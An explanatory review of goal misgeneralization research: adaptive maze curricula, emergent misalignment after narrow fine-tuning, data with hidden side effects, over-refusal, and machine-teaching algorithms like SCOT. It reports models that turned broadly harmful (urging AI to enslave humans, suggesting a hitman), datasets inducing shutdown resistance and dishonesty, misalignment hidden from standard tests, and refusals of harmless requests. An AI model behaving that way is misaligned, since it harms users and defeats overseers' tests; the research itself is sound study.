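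The adversaries usually selected distinguishing mazes much more often than random sampling would have. In the first game, random training needed about 10% of mazes to be distinguishing, while every regret-based method was robust at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with exact rewards was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. In the two cheese games, 0.001% is roughly 16 distinguishing mazes among 1.6 million new ones, so nearly all of the useful training must have come from replaying and editing those few mazes.

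The extra search roughly doubled training time, because the agent had to play new levels just so that the adversary could score them. The training also didn't make every agent fully robust. When the researchers moved the cheese to each open square of one maze in turn, some trained agents failed to collect it from certain squares.

### Where searching by regret fails

With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than plain random training in keys and chests. The distinguishing mazes there had three chests instead of ten, so the agent rarely earned a high reward by luck. If the agent has never done well in a maze, its best past reward is low, and the estimate wrongly suggests that there is little to gain. The adversary then skips the mazes the agent most needs. ACCEL's editing seems to have made this worse by giving the adversary more ways to follow a bad estimate.

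Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that identifying them gets harder as the environment grows. They propose a new estimate and a new way of generating levels, which together consistently outperformed existing methods at training capable agents. Better estimates should also help an adversary find levels that expose a wrong goal, but this needs to be tested separately because an agent can become more capable without its goal improving.

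*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) picks levels by "learnability" rather than regret, favoring those the agent solves some of the time. This could be a poor way to correct a wrong goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner never collects cheese from the far side of the maze, so mazes with cheese there would look too hard to be worth practicing. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

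None of the methods helped much when the random mix contained no distinguishing mazes and the edits couldn't create any, because an adversary can only replay mazes it has found. When the researchers let ACCEL freely move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it filled its store with distinguishing mazes even when the random mix contained none. This also worked with the practical estimate.

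Someone still has to decide what the editor may change. For the assistant, a program that only rewrites file names and payment amounts would never produce an email without a warning box. It would also need to be able to remove the box or swap one kind of action for another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in a formal setting that even a perfect optimizer may learn the wrong goal when no available situation separates it from the intended one.

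The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels that the adversary picks. This is easy to arrange for cheese but harder for an assistant, because a scoring program is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. Suppose the program mistakenly penalizes the assistant for asking before it sends a certain kind of email. The assistant would appear to have high regret whenever it correctly asked, so the adversary would keep picking those emails until the assistant stopped asking. Under random training, the error might have had little effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there.

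### Where and when the examples appear

A developer also has to choose how far the distinguishing examples should depart from the usual ones. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level. The resulting agents could collect coins anywhere in a level, including the first 80%, where they had never seen one. Here the coin's position varied throughout training, so distinguishing levels were probably far more common than 2%, but the coins didn't need to appear in every part of a level.

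Langosco and colleagues had less success in a maze. They trained one agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, and others with the cheese anywhere within progressively larger regions around that corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly restricted the cheese in the distinguishing mazes to a region near the corner. The regret-based methods sometimes worked, while random training did badly regardless of the region's size.

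One likely reason is that an agent following the proxy loses too little reward on nearby examples. If the cheese is two squares from the corner, a mouse can go to the corner, look around and still collect it after only a short delay. This complicates the earlier advice to place negative examples close to the edge of a rule, which came from people teaching other people. A learner that reasons about its teacher could learn a lot from the recycle-bin example, but a learner trained on rewards learns much from it only if asking there substantially reduces the reward.

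Timing also matters, according to Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again, with a different object as the goal. They tested 108 of these agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects to see which object in each pair an agent would go for.

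The preferences agents learned in the first stage often lasted through the second, even for colors and shapes that no longer earned a reward. When both goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For instance, an agent that trained on a red cross and then a red ring would have a weaker preference for rings than if the first object had been another color. Swapping the order of the two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

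By analogy, suppose the assistant first trains on deletions with warning boxes and then on emails with warning boxes. The second stage adds a new kind of action, but the assistant may keep relying on the box and learn little about emails. It would be safer to include examples that separate the box from the intended goal from the start than to add them later.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, although the large number of similar agents partly compensates. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training, and a version that ignored the order of the training stages did nearly as well as the full one. Order therefore seems to explain a fairly small part of the differences in preferences. Their agents tended to generalize by shape more than by color, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line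 favored color, so even the direction of a bias can change between setups.

### From mazes to language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021. They gave it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x+y-3$ by first asking the user for the value of each unknown. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given $6+2$, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?"

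Gopher had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering. This is the same error as "ask before everything", and it has the same cause, since no example showed the computer answering without asking. The prompt's opening instructions stated that the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values, but that wasn't enough. Gopher is an old model, and current models probably wouldn't ask what 6 is, but they could still make this mistake where the right answer is less obvious, such as whether changing a shared calendar is hard to undo.

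Shah and colleagues didn't try adding examples with no unknowns, so we can't tell from their experiment how many would have fixed the problem. In the experiment with ambiguous reviews and other texts, GPT-3's prompts included distinguishing examples, but on average these raised its performance only to about chance.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations may need a different share of distinguishing examples because it penalizes mistakes differently. The 1% calculation relied on an agent losing at most 1 in any level, but the logarithmic loss used in imitation training has no upper limit. A model that gives the right action a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9 on that example. Mistakes this confident on 1% of the examples add 0.069 to the average loss, rather than 0.01. Rare distinguishing examples should therefore have more effect on training. However, the model can also reduce the loss without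 learning the intended rule, by memorizing those examples or becoming less confident.

Developers are starting to use adaptive training environments for language models too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) includes regret-based design among the ways to build environments for models that reason at length before answering. The purpose is to give a model the tasks it can learn the most from. To correct a wrong goal, the tasks would also have to include situations where the proxy fails, and the score would have to reflect what the developers wanted.

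*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for scoring each step of a task, instead of only the result, comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that such scoring detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. It might have missed the wrong goal in CoinRun, because nearly every jump the agent made on its way past the coin was good. A scorer that checked only whether the agent had cleared the next obstacle would have scored it highly.

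## When does narrow training produce a goal that is too broad?

After fine-tuning on examples of one narrow kind, some language models change their behavior on subjects that the examples never mention. When the change makes a model harmful or deceptive, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. People who see three Dalmatians called feps, by contrast, usually conclude that the word covers only Dalmatians.

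### Insecure code and its controls

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with a program that had an undisclosed security flaw. One program copied a file as requested but also gave everyone on the machine permission to change the copy.

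As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding requests. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

To measure this, the researchers asked eight such questions many times and had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer, while the fine-tuned version gave one 20% of the time. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

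Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, on compliance with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code with the prompts changed so that the user asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class about security. None of these models misbehaved similarly. The last comparison is the most informative because the programs were the same and only the apparent reason for writing them differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the perceived intent behind the code affects what the model learns. Someone who slips flawed code to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious in other ways too, but someone who supplies it on request need not be.

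They describe the resulting misbehavior as diffuse rather than directed at a goal, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. The experiments therefore measure how far a learned disposition spreads, which isn't quite the same as the scope of a goal. But in both cases the examples leave open how broadly the model should apply what it learned.

The misbehavior was also strongest where the situation resembled the training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil, with those instructions removed from the training data. The trained model gave misaligned answers most often when questions came in the same format as the sequences. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to respond in the form of Python code. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which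 OpenAI traced to its "Nerdy" personality, also spread to other contexts but remained much stronger in the original one. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, making goblins nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

### How well the finding has held up

The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

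Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They compared a copy of each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code in both training runs, and three more were in one run. Those two models both have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. Betley and colleagues also report stronger effects in larger models. They argue in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that this fits their explanation, because inferring the intention behind a dataset takes fairly advanced reasoning.

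Training on bad advice seems to produce broad misalignment more readily than training on bad code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B was misaligned about 42% of the time after training on medical data but never after training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, using 168 prompts from outside those subjects.

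A model that answers badly after fine-tuning may have become less capable rather than misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets and measuring capability alongside eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good responses, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. So the bad responses, rather than fine-tuning itself, cause the misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment still misbehaved in quite different ways.

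Superficial properties of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The effect is real, but a rate measured on one combination of model, dataset and questions is weak evidence of how another will behave.

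### Harmless examples with broad effects

Harmless examples can also produce a goal that is too broad. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work by Betley's group in which models trained on outdated names for birds began to respond as if they were living in the 19th century. "Use the old names for birds" would have fit the examples, but the models learned something much broader.

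Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found similar effects with data that a company might plausibly use. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that leaned right or left. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose, and mentioned no parties or politicians. A judge model then scored from 0 to 1 the political lean of the fine-tuned models' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. The researchers also tried smaller datasets of practical business advice and of guidance for human resources departments.

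| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Human resources guidance | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

Fifty examples about hiring and performance reviews moved the model's politics nearly as far as 200 about economics, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee a small side effect. The shifts reached everyday topics like vacation planning, but answers to questions meant to be apolitical, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, shifted much less than GPT-4.1, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Even training on economics answers written to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right.

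The models trained on right-leaning data also became more likely to choose right over left, clockwise over counterclockwise and starboard over port, which is hard to explain as an inference about the kind of person who would write the answers. They picked the right-hand option about 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and about 41% for models trained on left-leaning data. Their choices between east and west didn't change. Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association between words, and some of the broader spread could have a similar origin.

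Ye and colleagues used search programs to find 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but have side effects on one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. When machine learning researchers saw examples from 64 datasets and tried to identify a behavior that the data would induce, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. We can't infer from this collection how common such datasets are, because the programs were designed to find them. But Ye and colleagues report that at least one arose by accident, a dataset meant to teach business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Given these results, developers would do better to have a model screen their demonstrations for side effects than to rely on reading them.

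### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two explanations of why narrow training has broad effects. On the inference account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about the kind of character it is supposed to be, then plays that character everywhere. On the accumulation account, training strengthens whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of that also happens to influence unrelated behavior, without anything like inference taking place.

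Either way, the model could have learned to misbehave only in code, but it didn't. Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed that training reaches the broad solution more easily. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), that work's measures of efficiency and stability both favored general misalignment over narrow misalignment. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the network can produce it, and stable if small disturbances don't undo it.

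A toy calculation shows how efficiency can favor breadth. Take the assistant that should ask before hard-to-undo actions, and suppose that training on deletions can adjust just two numbers. One, $g$, is a general tendency to check with the user. The other, $c$, affects only deletions. The assistant's inclination to ask is then

$$f_{\text{deletions}}=kg+c,\qquad f_{\text{elsewhere}}=kg,$$

where $k$ is how strongly the existing network connects the general tendency to behavior. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the training examples. If both start at zero, $g$ therefore stays $k$ times as large as $c$, which gives

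$$\frac{f_{\text{elsewhere}}}{f_{\text{deletions}}}=\frac{k^2}{k^2+1}.$$

With $k=1$, half of what the assistant learns about deletions carries over to everything else, and with $k=3$, 90% does. The broad solution also requires a smaller change. Raising $f_{\text{deletions}}$ by 1 through $c$ alone takes a change of size 1, while the mixture that training finds takes only $1/\sqrt{k^2+1}$, or about 0.32 when $k=3$.

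More examples of deletions would increase both inclinations without changing the ratio between them. Each deletion made the Bayesian learner more confident that only deletions mattered, but this learner never makes that shift. It would learn the narrow rule only if other examples penalized it for asking in cases that don't involve deletion.

Real networks are far more complicated, but some results fit this picture. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how strongly models picked up a bad habit in the training domain with how strongly they showed it in another. For each pair of domains, the two measures rose together along nearly the same line (after a standard transformation of the percentages) across model families, model sizes and the usual training settings. But narrow solutions did exist. When training could change only the last three layers, a model could learn the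 habit in the training domain without unsafe behavior spreading to others.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules, which set how the size of each training step changes over time. None produced a model that fit the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, models that fit the training data more closely were also more misaligned. This only modestly supports Soligo and Turner's explanation, because changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to steer training toward another solution.

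The evidence on timing fits the toy calculation less well, because the calculation predicts that the narrow skill and the broad side effect grow together from the start. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't stop partway, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment with little loss of skill. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping, because their Qwen models were still getting better at the task when misalignment became detectable.

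The delay may partly reflect how researchers detect misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if it wasn't significantly worse than its twin, so this test could miss a small change. Nadaf looked for smaller changes by calculating how the first training step would alter the probabilities of harmful and harmless answers in Qwen2.5-14B. The first step on insecure code already favored harmful answers to unrelated questions slightly more than the first step on the teaching version did.

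Nadaf also tested whether the general tendency exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the original model identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. This pattern was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking it during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to a model without the bad training caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

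This is good evidence that bad training draws on something the model already has. But it doesn't offer a way to teach a narrow lesson, because the models with the pattern blocked didn't learn the bad advice either. It also doesn't settle whether intent matters as much as the GPT-4o experiment suggested. When Nadaf's models answered questions freely, those trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%. The effect is weak in a model this small, so this result doesn't overturn the one from GPT-4o. Still, the teaching control has to work in more models before the argument can rely on it much. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment unresolved.

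### Why repetition narrows a word but not a model's behavior

The two cases differ most clearly in what the learner believes beforehand. Nobody has any expectations about feps, so a learner shown three Dalmatians only has to work out what a new word covers. GPT-4o already had a strong habit of helping people, and the 6,000 flawed programs contradicted it. A person who discovered that an accountant had cheated every client would probably stop trusting the accountant about other things too, even though the evidence was only about accounts. Judging someone's character may therefore be a better human comparison for GPT-4o's case than learning a word.

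Schreiber and Goldstein have some evidence that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, even after accounting for model size. They caution that such models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

The training signal differs as well. Imitation training that scores only the responses does not directly train a model to treat the fact that every request was about code as a suspicious coincidence. Zhang and colleagues, Schreiber and Goldstein, and Domingues and colleagues all trained their models this way, leaving the users' prompts out of the loss. Training the same models to predict the prompts too would be a simple test of whether this explains part of the contrast.

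Researchers have compared fine-tuning with prompting. Graham and colleagues put five of the economics examples in GPT-4.1's prompt instead of training on them. On new economics questions, the prompt moved the model's answers nearly as far as fine-tuning did, but on most other subjects it moved them much less. Examples of insecure code in a prompt didn't produce broad misalignment. The fine-tuned models had seen 50 to 200 examples four times each, so they had far more to learn from, and these results may not mean that models generalize more narrowly from a prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study by Afonin and colleagues in which medical and security examples in a prompt did cause misalignment, at rates of 2% to 17%.

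*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides the best direct test of the prior. In its experiments, a model was first fine-tuned on one task as its default self, with no system prompt (the opening instructions that can assign it a role). This made the effects of later fine-tuning under a different prompt spread more widely to other contexts. Developers therefore can't judge the scope of a dataset without knowing what the model learned before it.

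People and models may be more alike in how they respond to the spread of examples. People extended *fep* further after seeing three kinds of dog than after seeing three Dalmatians. When Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects, the rate of misaligned answers was 26.9%, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects. This difference is in the same direction as the human result, but it wasn't statistically reliable, and a mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%. A finer measure, based on the probability of harmful answers, did show a small extra effect from combining four subjects. But in the comparison with a simple merger of the four separately trained models, that effect reversed once Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of harmless answers.

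### Mixing in ordinary examples

In the toy calculation, examples from other subjects would stop the general tendency from growing. In practice, developers can mix good answers on those subjects into the narrow dataset. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which broad misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. Political shifts were harder to prevent. Graham and colleagues mixed their economics data with an equal amount of general-purpose assistant data. The right-leaning model then remained significantly shifted in only two of ten categories, but the left-leaning model was still shifted in all ten, by about half as much as before.

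Mixing harmless data with the bad data may only hide the problem, even when it seems to work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on such a mixture could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad examples. Further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers had the same weakness, as did inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that accounts for the bad behavior.

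This may be because ordinary examples contradict the rule "misbehave everywhere" but not the rule "misbehave when the request looks like the training data". Similarly, thousands of conversations about history or cooking wouldn't contradict the rule "ask before every action on a computer", but a demonstration of opening a file without asking would.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training regularly produces this kind of error. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and it also refuses harmless ones that look similar. Researchers call this over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill a python process", which sounds violent but means stopping a program written in Python.

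*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces overly broad refusal to the demonstrations. Safety datasets pair harmful requests with refusals, but those requests also contain much harmless language. The model learns to refuse in response to both the harmful content and the harmless language, much as the assistant could learn to ask whenever it sees a warning box. Training doesn't penalize the model for refusing "kill a python process" if no such request appears in the data.

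Contrasting examples are the natural remedy, and some evidence supports them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes two types of methods it considers effective. One changes the boundary between refusing and answering during training, for instance by adding a stage before safety training that teaches the model to tell harmful requests from harmless lookalikes. The other leaves the training data alone and adjusts the model's internal activity in the layers most involved in safety. But these methods don't explain why correctly labeled data leads to over-refusal, so it is hard to predict how many contrasts a new dataset would need or how close they should be.

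Two common tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, use requests that sound dangerous but are harmless in context. A model that refused nothing would score perfectly on harmless requests, so a lower refusal rate on them doesn't by itself mean that the model has learned a better boundary. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures over-refusal together with compliance with harmful requests. Developers of the file-deleting assistant would likewise need to measure both needless questions and irreversible actions taken without asking.

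## How can one compute a small set of demonstrations that rules out rival goals?

A demonstration in which the assistant opens a file without asking rules out some wrong goals, and one in which it asks before sending an email rules out others. If developers can list the wrong goals an assistant might learn, they can compute which demonstrations they need. This is a problem in machine teaching, the study of choosing the smallest or best set of examples for a learner whose learning method the teacher knows.

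### Machine learning in reverse

In machine learning, a program starts with examples and searches for a rule that fits them. In machine teaching, the teacher starts with the rule and searches for examples that will lead the learner to it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write one version of the problem as

$$\min_{D}\ \text{TeachingCost}(D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta)\le\varepsilon,\quad \hat\theta=\text{MachineLearning}(D).$$

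$D$ is the set of examples and $\hat\theta$ is what the learner concludes from it. The cost is often the number of examples, and the risk measures how far $\hat\theta$ is from what the teacher wanted. To solve the problem exactly, the teacher has to know what the learner would conclude from any set of examples.

Choosing demonstrations well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the assistant should ask before any payment above a limit between \$0 and \$1,000, and the developers want it to learn that limit to within a dollar. For a problem of this form, Zhu and colleagues calculate that a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the range each time, so it needs about ten. Developers who know that the limit is \$50 need only two demonstrations, one of the assistant paying \$49.50 without asking and one of it asking before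 it pays \$50.50.

Developers who already know the rule may still need to teach it by example, because a teacher can't always hand a rule over directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can tell types of rock apart but can't transfer that ability directly to a student. Similarly, developers can say whether the assistant should ask before a particular action, but they don't know how to write that judgment into the weights of a neural network.

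### Choosing demonstrations from a table

Suppose the developers want an assistant to ask before taking actions that are hard to undo. They worry that it might learn one of four rival rules instead: ask only before deletions, always ask, ask when a warning box appears, or ask when money is involved. The developers can record four situations, including a font change that brings up a warning about the page layout.

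| Situation | Intended | Only before deletions | Always | When a warning box appears | When money is involved | Rivals ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file; warning box | ask | ask | ask | ask | go ahead | 1 |
| Send an email; no box | ask | go ahead | ask | go ahead | go ahead | 3 |
| Open a document; no box | go ahead | go ahead | ask | go ahead | go ahead | 1 |
| Change a font; warning box | go ahead | go ahead | ask | ask | go ahead | 2 |

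The deletion rules out only the money rule, and adding more deletions would not rule out the other three rivals. The email rules out three of the four rivals, and the document rules out the fourth, "always ask". No single situation rules out all four, so two demonstrations are the minimum.

Finding the fewest demonstrations that rule out every rival goal is a *set cover* problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. The items are the rivals, and each demonstration gives the set of rivals it rules out. Finding the exact minimum can take far too long when there are many situations, so programs usually work greedily. They pick the demonstration that rules out the most remaining rivals, cross those rivals off, and repeat.

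After choosing the email, a greedy program would score the document and the font change equally, since either one removes "always ask". The font change is safer because it also rules out "ask if the action is hard to undo or a warning box appears", a rival goal that isn't in the table.

Another unlisted rule, "ask before deletions and outgoing messages", fits all four situations, so the developers would still need to demonstrate something like a purchase to rule it out. The computation can only rule out listed rivals using listed situations. Listing every conceivable rival wouldn't work either, because a learner that treated them all as possible would need a demonstration of every kind of action.

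### Describing rivals by their weights

Developers can avoid naming rivals one by one if they can describe a whole family of them with numbers. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for learners that watch someone's behavior and infer the reward it was meant to earn, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that the reward in a situation $s$ is a weighted sum of its features:

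$$R(s)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(s)$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ lists the features, and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ specify how good or bad each one is. Every choice of weights is a possible goal, so there are infinitely many rivals.

When an expert takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the learner can infer that $a$ was at least as good as any alternative $b$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the total amount of each feature that the expert can expect after taking $a$ and acting well from then on, with later steps counting for less. The demonstration then tells the learner that

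$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,b)\big)\ge 0.$$

The weights that satisfy this inequality lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Each further demonstration can rule out more of the possible weights.

A simplified version of the assistant shows how the cuts combine. Suppose asking is worth $w_u$ if the action is hard to undo, plus $w_b$ if a warning box appears, minus a cost $c$ for interrupting the user. The assistant should ask when the total is positive. The four situations in the table then give four constraints:

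- Asking before the deletion: $w_u+w_b\ge c$
- Asking before the email: $w_u\ge c$
- Opening the document without asking: $c\ge 0$
- Changing the font without asking: $w_b\le c$

If the learner assumes that a warning box never makes asking less worthwhile ($w_b\ge 0$), two of these constraints are redundant. The email constraint implies the deletion constraint, and the font constraint implies the document constraint. The remaining two give $w_b\le c\le w_u$. Apart from ties, this means that a hard-to-undo action justifies an interruption and a warning box alone does not, which is the intended rule. The email and the font change are therefore enough to teach it.

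Without that assumption, the learner needs all four demonstrations, because it might consider a rule like "ask before hard-to-undo actions unless a warning box appears", which only the deletion contradicts.

### Brown and Niekum's algorithm

Brown and Niekum call their method Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT. It has five steps:

1. Find the best behavior under the true reward, and compute the feature totals $\mu$ for each action in each situation.
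2. Write down every half-space constraint that this behavior implies. Together they mark out all the weights for which it is the best behavior.
3. Remove the redundant constraints. For each one, a linear program (a standard optimization method) checks whether the others already imply it.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from every possible starting situation, and record which of the remaining constraints each one enforces.
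5. Pick the demonstration that enforces the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until none are left.

SCOT isn't designed to teach the exact weights, because many different weights lead to the same behavior. For example, doubling all the weights doesn't change the behavior.

One of their small examples shows why the starting situation matters. An agent has to reach the exit of a six-cell grid with one gray cell. If it starts where a route around the gray cell is as short as a route through it, the demonstration shows only that gray is no better than white. If it starts in the far corner, avoiding the gray cell means visiting five cells instead of three. The agent takes the detour anyway, which shows that a gray cell is at least 2.5 times as bad as a white one. Similarly, a demonstration in which the assistant interrupts a user who is in a hurry would reveal more about the importance of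 asking than one in which the user is idle.

Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random grids, each with 81 cells of eight kinds. Each demonstration was a single action in a single cell. They had a standard learner infer weights from the demonstrations, then counted how often the resulting behavior was wrong.

| How they chose demonstrations | Average number | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
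| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |
| Older method, most precise setting | 8.5 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |

Choosing demonstrations at random led to roughly 15 times as many mistakes as choosing about the same number with SCOT. Removing redundant constraints cut the number of demonstrations by about three quarters with almost no loss of accuracy.

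The older method, by Cakmak and Lopes, picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the remaining possible weights, but it tends to stop too early. If two actions in a cell are equally good and the method demonstrates both, the possible weights shrink to a flat slice. A slice has no volume, so the method stops, even though the slice may still contain many rival goals.

With randomly chosen demonstrations, the learner still got about 90% of the actions right. But those demonstrations came from all over the grid. A dataset made up mostly of deletions would be much less varied, so developers who now record whatever is convenient might gain more from a method like SCOT than this comparison suggests.

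Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for learners that request demonstrations. In 100 slightly larger grids, the best of three request strategies came close to SCOT. With that strategy, the learner asked about the situations where its current best guess could go most wrong. Developers who can't compute a teaching set might therefore get much of the benefit by finding where the model is unsure and a mistake would be serious.

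### When one environment is not enough

Suppose the developers record everything on an operating system that shows a warning box before every hard-to-undo action and at no other time. On that system, only the sum $w_u+w_b$ affects what the assistant does. Setting $w_u=2$ and $w_b=0$ produces the same behavior as setting $w_u=0$ and $w_b=2$, although the first makes the assistant respond to irreversibility and the second to the box. More feedback on that system cannot separate the two goals, but a single email on a system that sends mail without a warning can.

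Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. If a second environment lets the features vary in a way that the first doesn't, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment and fails in the second. They also compute the range of weights that remains possible after a learner has seen all the best behavior in each of 200 random six-cell grids. This range is narrow for some layouts and wide for others.

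Their extension of SCOT, called HSCOT, therefore chooses environments as well as examples. It first pools every constraint that feedback in any of the training environments could produce. It then repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new constraints, until the chosen environments cover the pool. Finally, it chooses pieces of feedback from those environments in the same greedy way. HSCOT makes these choices before training, using the true reward, whereas the regret-based methods for choosing mazes reacted to an agent's failures during training.

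HSCOT can use four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two courses of action, corrections of the agent's actions, and emergency stops. If the person giving the feedback makes no mistakes, all four produce constraints of the same form, so the algorithm can mix them freely.

Larian and colleagues compared HSCOT with uniform teaching, which spreads the same number of feedback items randomly over the environments. They used 50 grids that shared a reward but had different layouts, and 50 more in which the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. They held out ten grids from each set during teaching and measured the learner's regret on them.

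HSCOT had zero regret in the ordinary grids and close to zero in the lava grids, while uniform teaching did worse throughout. HSCOT also covered all of the constraints, while uniform teaching covered only a small fraction with the same amount of feedback. Uniform teaching's low coverage is the more informative result, because HSCOT is designed to continue until it covers every constraint.

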